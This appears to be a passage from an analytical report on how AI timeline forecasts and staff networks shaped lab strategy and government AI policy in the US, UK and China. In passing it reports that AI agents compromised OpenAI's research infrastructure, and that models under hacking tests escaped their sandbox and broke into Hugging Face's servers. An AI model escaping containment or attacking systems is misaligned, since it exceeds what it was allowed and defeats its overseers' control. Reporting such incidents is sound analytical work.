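New leadership is another possible cause of the changes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes "a year of significant transition" and starts with the executive director's departure. MIRI and 80,000 Hours also had fairly new chief executives when they announced their changes. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that Bourgon's appointment coincided with the new strategy, and Niel Bowerman took over at 80,000 Hours in January 2024, 14 months before his announcement.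 This explanation is weak for MIRI, where Bourgon had been chief operating officer and Yudkowsky and Soares stayed on. It is more plausible for 80,000 Hours, which was also separating from its parent charity in spring 2025.

### OpenAI's dates for automated research

AI companies publish their own timelines. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI said it expected to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It called these "internal dates" and warned that it might be completely wrong about them (*Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety*, 2025). Sam Altman also called them a goal that "we may totally fail at" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025).

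A company's goal is harder to grade than a forecast because the company can work towards it and also decide what counts as reaching it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met the first goal on time. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was by then using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

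OpenAI names no outside forecast as a source for either date. It credits only one outside work with shaping the analysis, Epoch AI's classification of research tasks, which it used to sort the agents' work. Automated research was also an old ambition. The Information called it the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and Altman described the two goals as the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). People at OpenAI had surely heard of AI 2027 by October 2025, but that passes only a hoop test, meaning that the forecast couldn't have influenced them otherwise, not that it did.

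OpenAI attributed its 2026 changes of plan to direct experience. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it imposed further restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

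According to figures OpenAI published, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59% in the week after these August restrictions. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI had moved much of its work to other models, and it kept March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher.

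### From the companies to the forecasters

When a company's plan agrees with a forecast, the forecast's ideas may have come from the company. AI 2027 lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had fallen to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. If OpenAI's plans later resembled the scenario, part of the reason may be that some of the scenario's ideas came from OpenAI.

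By 2026 the forecasters were using company data openly. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague estimate when AI will automate coding at the leading company. Their preferred method uses "coding uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automation = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at automation − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

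Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 now and 20 at automation, with a doubling time of five months. Reaching automation would then take about 4.2 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 19), or 21 months, from summer 2026 to spring 2028.

Much of the evidence for these guesses comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's long-run trend. With that doubling time and an uplift of 4 in April 2026, the wait would be only nine months, ending in early 2027.

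Kokotajlo discounted the employees' figures because people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. He also had a private estimate of 1.7 from another researcher. His reasoning is sensible, but his date can move by more than a year depending on how much he trusts one company's staff.

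The team also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue and METR's measurements of task length. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", but they are less independent than he suggests. He chose the parameters for all three, and two of them rely on company data. The team also concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. Counting the methods as three separate pieces of evidence would therefore overstate the case.

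His date for automated coding is now very close to OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, though these are different milestones and there is no sign that either side copied the other. A forecaster who worked at OpenAI and uses Anthropic's surveys would probably end up near the companies' own expectations even if no executive had read him. The agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence about his influence on OpenAI. An internal OpenAI roadmap would be much better evidence. If a version from before April 2025 already gave the date as March 2028, AI 2027 couldn't have been the source. If the date changed after AI 2027 came out and a memo cited the scenario, that would be evidence that the scenario had influenced it.

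Influence can also be circular. A scenario might persuade some of Anthropic's engineers that automation is near, and they might then give higher estimates of their own uplift in the next survey. The forecasters would read the survey as confirmation. Measurements that don't depend on the engineers' opinions, such as METR's, are the best protection against this.

### Can stated reasons be trusted?

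The reasons organisations give may be biased, because they write these announcements for people whose money or labour they want. MIRI said that one purpose of its 2024 update was to solicit donations and find out what potential donors thought. Forecasting that advanced AI will arrive soon makes giving more urgent and a job more exciting, and it helps a company explain an enormous computing budget. Organisations also present themselves favourably when they aren't raising money, as 80,000 Hours (2025) did when it reviewed its work from 2023 to mid-2025. It warned that the review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly in a short document.

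MIRI took a financial risk when it changed its plans in 2023. It didn't know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for lobbying and books, and it wrote that poor support would force it to scale back drastically. It thought the new message might be easier to sell because it was simpler. Still, if it had only wanted to please its existing donors, keeping its old plans would have been safer. In December 2025 it raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It later received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supports Good Ventures. The change at 80,000 Hours upset some of its audience, including a reader who was "deeply saddened" to lose the organisation as it had been.

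Later budgets and hiring can show that a plan changed, but not why. MIRI would have hired the same communications staff whether it was responding to GPT-4, to its failed research or to a forecast. A better test is whether the plan changes when the stated reason weakens. 80,000 Hours, for example, kept its plan after pushing back its forecast date. Reasons that leaders wrote down before they had a new plan to defend also deserve more trust. Soares's 2020 admission that MIRI's research had largely failed is the most believable reason in any of these cases, because it was embarrassing and came three years before MIRI had a new strategy to announce.

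## Staff, advisers and funders as a separate channel

Officials who never read a forecast can still hear its conclusions from a colleague who has. In late 2023 Politico published several articles on how concern about catastrophic AI risk was reaching the US government through staff and advisers with ties to Open Philanthropy. If forecasts influenced policy mainly through people, searches for citations and borrowed phrases will miss most of that influence. But these staff and advisers also had views on China, bioweapons and computer security, so the ideas they brought into government may not have come from forecasts.

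### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its early fellows came from AI or biotechnology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarises Politico's findings from October 2023. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI rules in the Senate under Chuck Schumer's lead, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related area. Richard Blumenthal, who had plans for licensing AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees developing AI rules.

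Lazzaro called this covert influence, but Horizon lists its fellows on its website. The arrangement is also legal, since the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government. The money came largely from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy, which they fund, and $11.8 million in 2023 from their foundation, Good Ventures. It also reports that nine fellows were placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

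All this is good evidence that fellows had access, but the evidence that any of them changed a bill is much weaker. The best lead involves Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Horizon says two other fellows worked on export controls. None of this work depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and many senators without a fellow also wanted to keep chips from China.

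### RAND and Biden's executive order

The case for RAND's influence is stronger because it concerns particular clauses. RAND is a large research organisation that does much of its work for the government, and its president, Jason Matheny, had worked at most of the relevant institutions. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) supplied to a House committee lists positions at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research programme; at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he founded; and at the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022.

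In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. President Biden signed the action, an executive order on AI, on October 30. When Politico reported the remark, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had given only initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico's sources said that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. These details appear in a hostile letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Both Matheny and the spokesperson acknowledged that RAND took part, though Matheny had reason to impress his own staff and the spokesperson had reason to play down RAND's role.

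Cruz added that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked at the White House and IARPA, made them in testimony on September 19, 41 days before the order. Readers can check Cruz's claim in the table, which compares Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, with the order's text in the Federal Register (2023).

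| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Owners report clusters able to do 10²⁰ operations a second; cloud companies report large training runs by foreigners | Higher threshold; customer checks only for foreigners |
| Developers must secure models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations describe their security | Same number, but a report and not a standard |
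| Independent assessors test these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results | No power to stop a release |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | An advisory board that includes industry | No safe harbour |
| Gene-synthesis companies check their customers | A screening framework, enforced through federal research funding | No general mandate |
| They screen orders of more than 50 base pairs | The same framework | No general mandate |

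"All six" is too strong, because the order covers most of Alstott's subjects but calls for reports where he wanted requirements. Its threshold for clusters is also about ten times his. The threshold is 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, since an H100, the leading chip at the time, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision then usual for training.

The figure of 10²⁶ is the most striking match. Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet made, so anyone who wanted a round number that exempted existing models might have chosen it. RAND was also advising the White House by then, so he may have been repeating a number from a draft. Either way, the match supports Politico's account that RAND and the White House were working on the same text. A dated draft would show who proposed the number.

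The testimony contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive. Alstott mainly argued that existing models could already help terrorists cause a pandemic, which is a claim about 2023. He also said that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, and a threshold above every existing model makes sense only if someone expects larger ones. That is a much more modest forecast than Cotra's or Aschenbrenner's. RAND staff probably influenced parts of section 4, but there's little sign that a published timeline influenced RAND's advice.

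Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND have attracted more attention than the clauses. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy lists another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion, and he used them for a training programme and a research fund, among other things. The October gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The April gift could have paid for some, but the public descriptions don't mention the order.

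### Buchanan and the chip controls

Earlier, Matheny had also brought Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET into the White House to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. But taxpayers covered Buchanan's salary, unlike the pay of Horizon's fellows, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for it every month.

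Buchanan became one of the main architects of Biden's limits on chip exports to China. The first came in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT, so public shock at chatbots can't explain why they began. The limits are therefore the best American example of people with an early interest in advanced AI affecting a large decision. But competition with China remains a strong alternative explanation, and Buchanan himself described his career as an effort to keep the United States ahead of China and to keep the technology safe. He said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

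### Hogarth's taskforce

In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, initially with a strong emphasis on building the country's own AI capacity. On June 18 it made Ian Hogarth the chair. Hogarth invested in AI companies and had just published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a clear focus on safety. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and senior national security officials. Its first partners included ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center and ARC Evals' parent organisation.

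Rishi Sunak announced his AI safety summit on June 7, 2023, 11 days before Hogarth's appointment, and the taskforce's budget predated both. These dates are a problem for the conclusion in Spiked (2023), a British opinion magazine, that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with the help of American billionaires. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers that June as panicked by the extinction statement when they were only beginning to consider what to do about chatbots.

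Hogarth is a more likely explanation for what the taskforce did next. Its partners came from a small field that he knew well, and a chair from the semiconductor industry might have spent the money on computers for British companies. But ministers had read his views in a national newspaper before they chose him, so they may have already decided to focus on safety and appointed him as a result. A shortlist of candidates would help settle this, especially if the others had wanted the taskforce to do something different.

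### Mapping people and ties

Network analysis is a more systematic way to study such connections. The researcher first decides who belongs in the network, for example everyone who worked on section 4, and what counts as a tie, such as a shared employer, a grant or a seat on a board. Each kind of tie needs its own label, because a grant to an employer isn't the same as a weekly meeting.

A common measure of a person's position is *betweenness*, the extent to which other people's shortest connections run through that person:

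betweenness of v = Σ (shortest paths between two others that pass through v ÷ all shortest paths between them)

The sum covers every pair of other members of the network. Suppose Matheny is tied to IARPA, CSET, the White House, RAND and the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, and these five have no other ties. They form ten pairs, each connected only through him, so his score is 10.

But he didn't hold these posts at the same time. In October 2023 he held only the last two, which form one pair, so his score falls to 1. A researcher may reasonably keep old ties in the network, because former colleagues still talk to each other, but has to state that choice. Dates are easy to get wrong. Cruz's letter of September 2024 described Matheny as a current trustee, although Anthropic had announced months earlier that he left in December 2023. That mistake weakens Cruz's argument only slightly, because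 Matheny was a trustee while the White House was finishing the order.

A connection on a map of staff and funders shows only that a forecast could have influenced a politician. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded Horizon, which placed a fellow with Senator Young. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there's a 50% chance such a fellow had read Cotra's report, a 20% chance that a fellow who had read it raised its dates with the senator, and a 10% chance that raising them changed a decision. There would then be a 1% chance that the forecast changed a decision by this route. The fellow may well have influenced the senator in other ways, but that wouldn't count as influence by the report.

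Comparing connected offices with similar unconnected ones is more useful. The next table shows 100 hypothetical Senate offices, some of which backed a bill on catastrophic AI risk.

| Offices | Number | Backed the bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fellow, all already active on technology | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Without a fellow, already active on technology | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Without a fellow, not previously active | 65 | 6 | 9% |

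Among offices with a fellow, 60% backed the bill, compared with 20% of the rest. Most of that gap disappears when offices with a fellow are compared with offices that were already active, because senators interested in technology are more likely to want a fellow. The remaining five percentage points amount to less than one senator, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small. Comparing each office before and after its fellow arrived would also help, though an office may ask for a fellow just as its interest is growing.

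Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Horizon. At least two cases fit poorly with the idea that a fellow determines what an office does. Politico reported that fellows worked with both the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. Within two months of that report, the science committee's leaders from both parties wrote to the government's standards agency, NIST, about its new AI Safety Institute, according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The commerce committee's senior Republican was Cruz, who attacked RAND and Horizon. But the two parties on a committee hire separate staff, so the fellow there may have worked for the Democrats.

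### What happened when the people left

If forecasts influenced policy mainly through documents, officials with no link to the forecasters should have acted on them too. JD Vance is the best-known reader without such a link, and the administration's policy hardly changed in the year after he read AI 2027. Influence that came mainly through people should instead show up as policies that begin when people linked to the forecasters are appointed and fade when they leave.

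The change of US administration is a poor test of the second prediction because it replaced the staff, the party and the programme together, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Most of Biden's leading AI staff have since gone to universities and think tanks, according to Pirate Wires. These events fit the prediction, but Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and would have done so whoever had drafted section 4.

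Later policy, made under officials who disliked the network that Politico had described, is more informative. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in this order resemble those in Biden's. The differences are large, since Trump's order is voluntary and deals mainly with hacking, while Biden's reporting rules were compulsory and covered more dangers. The Trump administration had also gone further than Biden in one case, by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

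The alarm over Mythos explains the return of government testing better than staff ties do. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules, noted that the White House at first considered making the tests compulsory. Still, not everyone had left. NIST kept its AI institute under a new name, and former fellows could have stayed in their agencies. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which makes the case for donating to Horizon, says that every fellow who finished the programme has remained in policy or public service. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million for RAND that May. Crediting these people with the 2026 order would require evidence that they helped draft it.

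Britain is the harder case for the staff explanation, because its policy changed while important people stayed. Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of Hogarth's taskforce. In January 2025 it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) describes the plan as treating AI as critical to economic growth. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise Sunak's summit and sat on the taskforce's advisory board, wrote the plan. The next month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on AI at the Paris summit, and renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, with Hogarth still as chair.

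Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, attributes the turn to Britain aligning itself with Washington's new priorities, and the timing fits. Her claim that the institute now works only on security risks is too strong, because in July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme of alignment research, the kind of work its early advisers cared about most. Staff may therefore have had more control over the institute's research than over the government's priorities. Other governments set up institutes after the British one, seven by Rachovitsa's count, without employing Hogarth's team. They had met British officials at summits, though, so documents were not the only channel of influence.

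### The political dispute

Many of the people and funders in these cases have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk. Critics disagree about what the movement wants from government. Some of Politico's sources feared that attention to distant catastrophes would spare technology companies from rules that were needed now, while conservatives tend to fear that the movement will bring too many rules. The Federalist (2024) attacked the appointment of Christiano, by then at NIST, for believing in a "50/50" chance that AI causes human extinction. In fact, he had written in 2023 that there was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most people would die.

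David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the broadest accusation in November 2025, when he blamed American distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations, many with the same few donors, and on a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. The map is useful evidence about funding, but the poll is much weaker evidence that a campaign caused the distrust, because the same survey found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where nobody has described a comparable campaign.

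By September 2026 the administration had turned the accusation into a public campaign. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes it as casting effective altruists as the enemy. The campaign shows that officials found effective altruists worth attacking, but it doesn't show that they had power.

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct its fellows' work. Horizon also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and a person close to it said that some fellows doubt the case for export controls, while others have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. These replies answer the charge that fellows take orders from donors, but they don't quite answer the concern that a donor can change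 what Congress works on just by paying for experts in one subject. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that rich people agreeing about a danger is no argument against it. He's right, but a forecast's supporters can have influence whether or not it is true.

The funders' financial interests complicate their defence. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Anthropic later lobbied to keep chip controls that Buchanan had helped design. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but an official reading its grantees' advice in 2022 would have wanted to know about Moskovitz's investment.

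Industry has its own, larger networks. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 on all issues, including AI, according to Lazzaro. Sacks, a venture capitalist, now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, which has just one scientist, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the administration told a handful of companies it wouldn't publish its framework for reviewing models, so other companies had to decide whether to take part without seeing it.

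A similar case against industry is about as convincing as Cruz's evidence against RAND. The White House considered compulsory testing, advisers aligned with industry objected, and the order Trump signed made testing voluntary. This sequence is consistent with industry influence, but also with an administration that already disliked regulation. RAND's critics, though, have further evidence in Matheny's remark and the reports of written drafts.

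## How Western forecasts were received in Chinese policy debate

China is a useful comparison because its officials could read the same forecasts and watch the same models improve as American officials, but had no Horizon fellows in their ministries and no RAND staff drafting their rules. If the arguments in *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* were strong enough to change policy by themselves, they should have had some detectable influence in Beijing as well.

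### Readers, from engineers to ministers

The technical public had the easiest access to Western forecasts. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who reads X when he wakes up and debates on LessWrong, a forum where many forecasters publish. Someone like him could have read AI 2027 in English on the day it came out, so a count of Chinese translations would understate how many engineers knew about it.

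*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) says that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse any interview with a figure such as Sam Altman. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity. A Chinese news site carried that report two days after Axios published the original story.

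Yu Huashen's *Human Survival Risk and Frontier AI Research*, published on Sina Finance in August 2026, clearly cites *Situational Awareness*, more than two years after that essay appeared. It summarises Aschenbrenner's argument about computing power, algorithms and unhobbling, and gives the AI Impacts survey's 5% median. Yu is an investment manager in Hong Kong, and Sina adds a notice that its columns are personal opinions.

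Yu's selection is almost the reverse of the American commission's, which included the race with China but nothing on control. He keeps the control problem, treats great-power rivalry as a danger, and wants international cooperation modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. He omits Aschenbrenner's view that the free world must prevail, and gives a looser date for AGI, "before 2030" instead of 2027.

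Researchers at official institutes are closer to policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses the phrase "world of ideas", from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, for the intellectuals who help inspire and frame policy. One of them is Zeng Yi, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In January 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a columnist in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper (Peng and Zeng, *Why Is the World Watching Superintelligence?*). Other intellectuals resist Western framing. In a text that CSET translated, a speaker named Zhu says that China can't simply imitate the West and should create "world-class technology through Chinese thought". Anyone who agreed with him would have a reason not to cite an American forecast, even if they found it persuasive.

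Chinese state media print Western estimates of the danger from AI. In October 2026, China Youth Daily's website carried Zhang's *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026), an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a French AI policy specialist who was attending a forum in Xiong'an. Miailhe attributes the 20% figure to pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and points out that aviation and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1%.

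The website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, had used a similar number in July. Zhong Yan's *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026) comments on an incident at OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had relaxed some safety limits but forbidden direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated environment, identified the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a place that might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers.

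Zhong then quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control entirely, Elon Musk's prediction that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong presents the incident as an example of what happens when America leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. The commentary closes by recommending measures such as early-warning systems, guardrails for models and clear limits on what AI agents may do. This looks like symbolic use, because the forecasts support an argument that the incident had prompted, and the criticism of America suits Beijing.

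### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, Qiushi's print edition carried Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

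In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers the language on existential risk in Qing's essay the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing doesn't call for slowing down.

The rest of the essay supports that doubt. The warning is one sentence near the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and the export controls of "certain countries". The proposed remedies include firm safety limits and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment. Qing would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster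 relief, which would be an odd choice for someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years.

Eleven days later, Qiushi's website reissued the essay's opening section as a separate article, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). It includes the sentence on survival but leaves out the remedies. The editors were evidently willing to publish the sentence again, but the reprint isn't independent evidence of a new policy. The same warning in a speech by Xi, or in a government document that gave companies new duties, would be much stronger evidence. For now, the essay probably matters most because it lets Chinese officials and scholars discuss extinction with less risk to their careers.

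Much of the essay's wording comes from Chinese sources rather than Californian ones. Its remedies include a 50-character passage on monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control that also appears in Zhong's July commentary. So does a 36-character passage against stretching the idea of national security. Both authors cite Xi's speech that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which is the most likely common source.

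The sentence on survival isn't in Zhong's commentary, though its parts have plausible sources elsewhere. The signs of models escaping constraints could easily refer to the Hugging Face incident. Loss of control was already an official concern, since Miailhe credited China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, with identifying it. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, recounts that the British mathematician Jack Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" 61 years ago. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both describe such an explosion, but so do many earlier writers, so the term is almost no evidence that Qing had read either. An episode from AI 2027 or a date for AGI would be better evidence, but the essay has neither.

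In an article in the internet regulator's journal, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen was the most senior official to discuss American AI that autumn, and he also did not rely on forecasts.

| Text (2026) | Standing | What it cites on advanced AI |
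|---|---|---|
| Yu, August | Personal column on a commercial site | *Situational Awareness*, AI Impacts |
| Miailhe interview, October | State media | Hinton's and Bengio's estimates |
| Zhong, July | Website of the party's theory journal | An incident at OpenAI, then Hinton and Musk |
| Chen, September | Minister, in a regulator's journal | Two American models |
| Qing, November | Print edition of the party's theory journal | Xi's speech; no forecast |

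Of the five texts, the more authoritative ones cite fewer forecasts. Five texts are too few to establish a pattern, and party authors are expected to quote Xi regardless of what they read, so a lack of citations doesn't show that they hadn't read the forecasts. If an internal translation of *Situational Awareness* prepared for officials in 2024 surfaced, it would show that they had seen it, but such documents rarely become public.

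### Problems of translation

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In December 2024, China's main AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment saw growing agreement with the West about catastrophic risk. China Media Project urged caution, because official standards released three months later give *anquan* a strongly political meaning. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards.

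An official who wants more AI *anquan* may therefore be thinking of censorship, hackers or runaway AI, and counting the word in policy documents wouldn't distinguish between them. Qing's sentence is unusually clear because it explicitly mentions human survival.

"Explosion" is less clear. Yu writes *zhineng baozha*, using the ordinary word for a bomb exploding. Qing writes *zhineng baofa*, which can also mean an outbreak or eruption, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The reference to AI developing its own goals makes "intelligence explosion" the more likely reading. The different wording also suggests that Qing wasn't copying from the source Yu used.

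The title *Situational Awareness* is even harder to search for in Chinese than in English. Yu translates it as *taishi ganzhi*, a common term for monitoring threats. The same four characters appear in Qing's Qiushi essay, in a list of tasks for which governments should use AI, so a careless search would count that essay as a citation of Aschenbrenner. Searching for names is also unreliable. Zhong translates Hugging Face literally and calls Meta by the Chinese word for "meta", so a search of party media for "OpenBrain", the fictional company in AI 2027, could miss a discussion of it.

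### AGI in Chinese plans

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a policy text that encourages work on AI agents and robots and calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence of the policy text uses *tongyong* again, for "general-purpose large models".

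| Document | Main aim for AI | Date | Place of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Make China the leading centre of AI innovation | 2030 | Not the goal |
| Party decision, July 2024 | Create a system for supervising AI *anquan* | 2029, for all the decision's reforms | Not the goal |
| AI Plus policy, 2025 | Spread AI through industry, science and government | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Not the goal |
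| Xi's four points, July 2026 | Open innovation, control, exchange between cultures, global governance | None | Not the goal |
| Text quoted by Qian | New kinds of AI and their use in industry | None in the passage | A path to explore |

The AI Plus policy aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These adoption targets fall on dates similar to those in American forecasts, but China had already chosen 2030 for its national goal in 2017, three years before Cotra's report. The party decision came only six weeks after *Situational Awareness*, and the party takes months to draft such documents.

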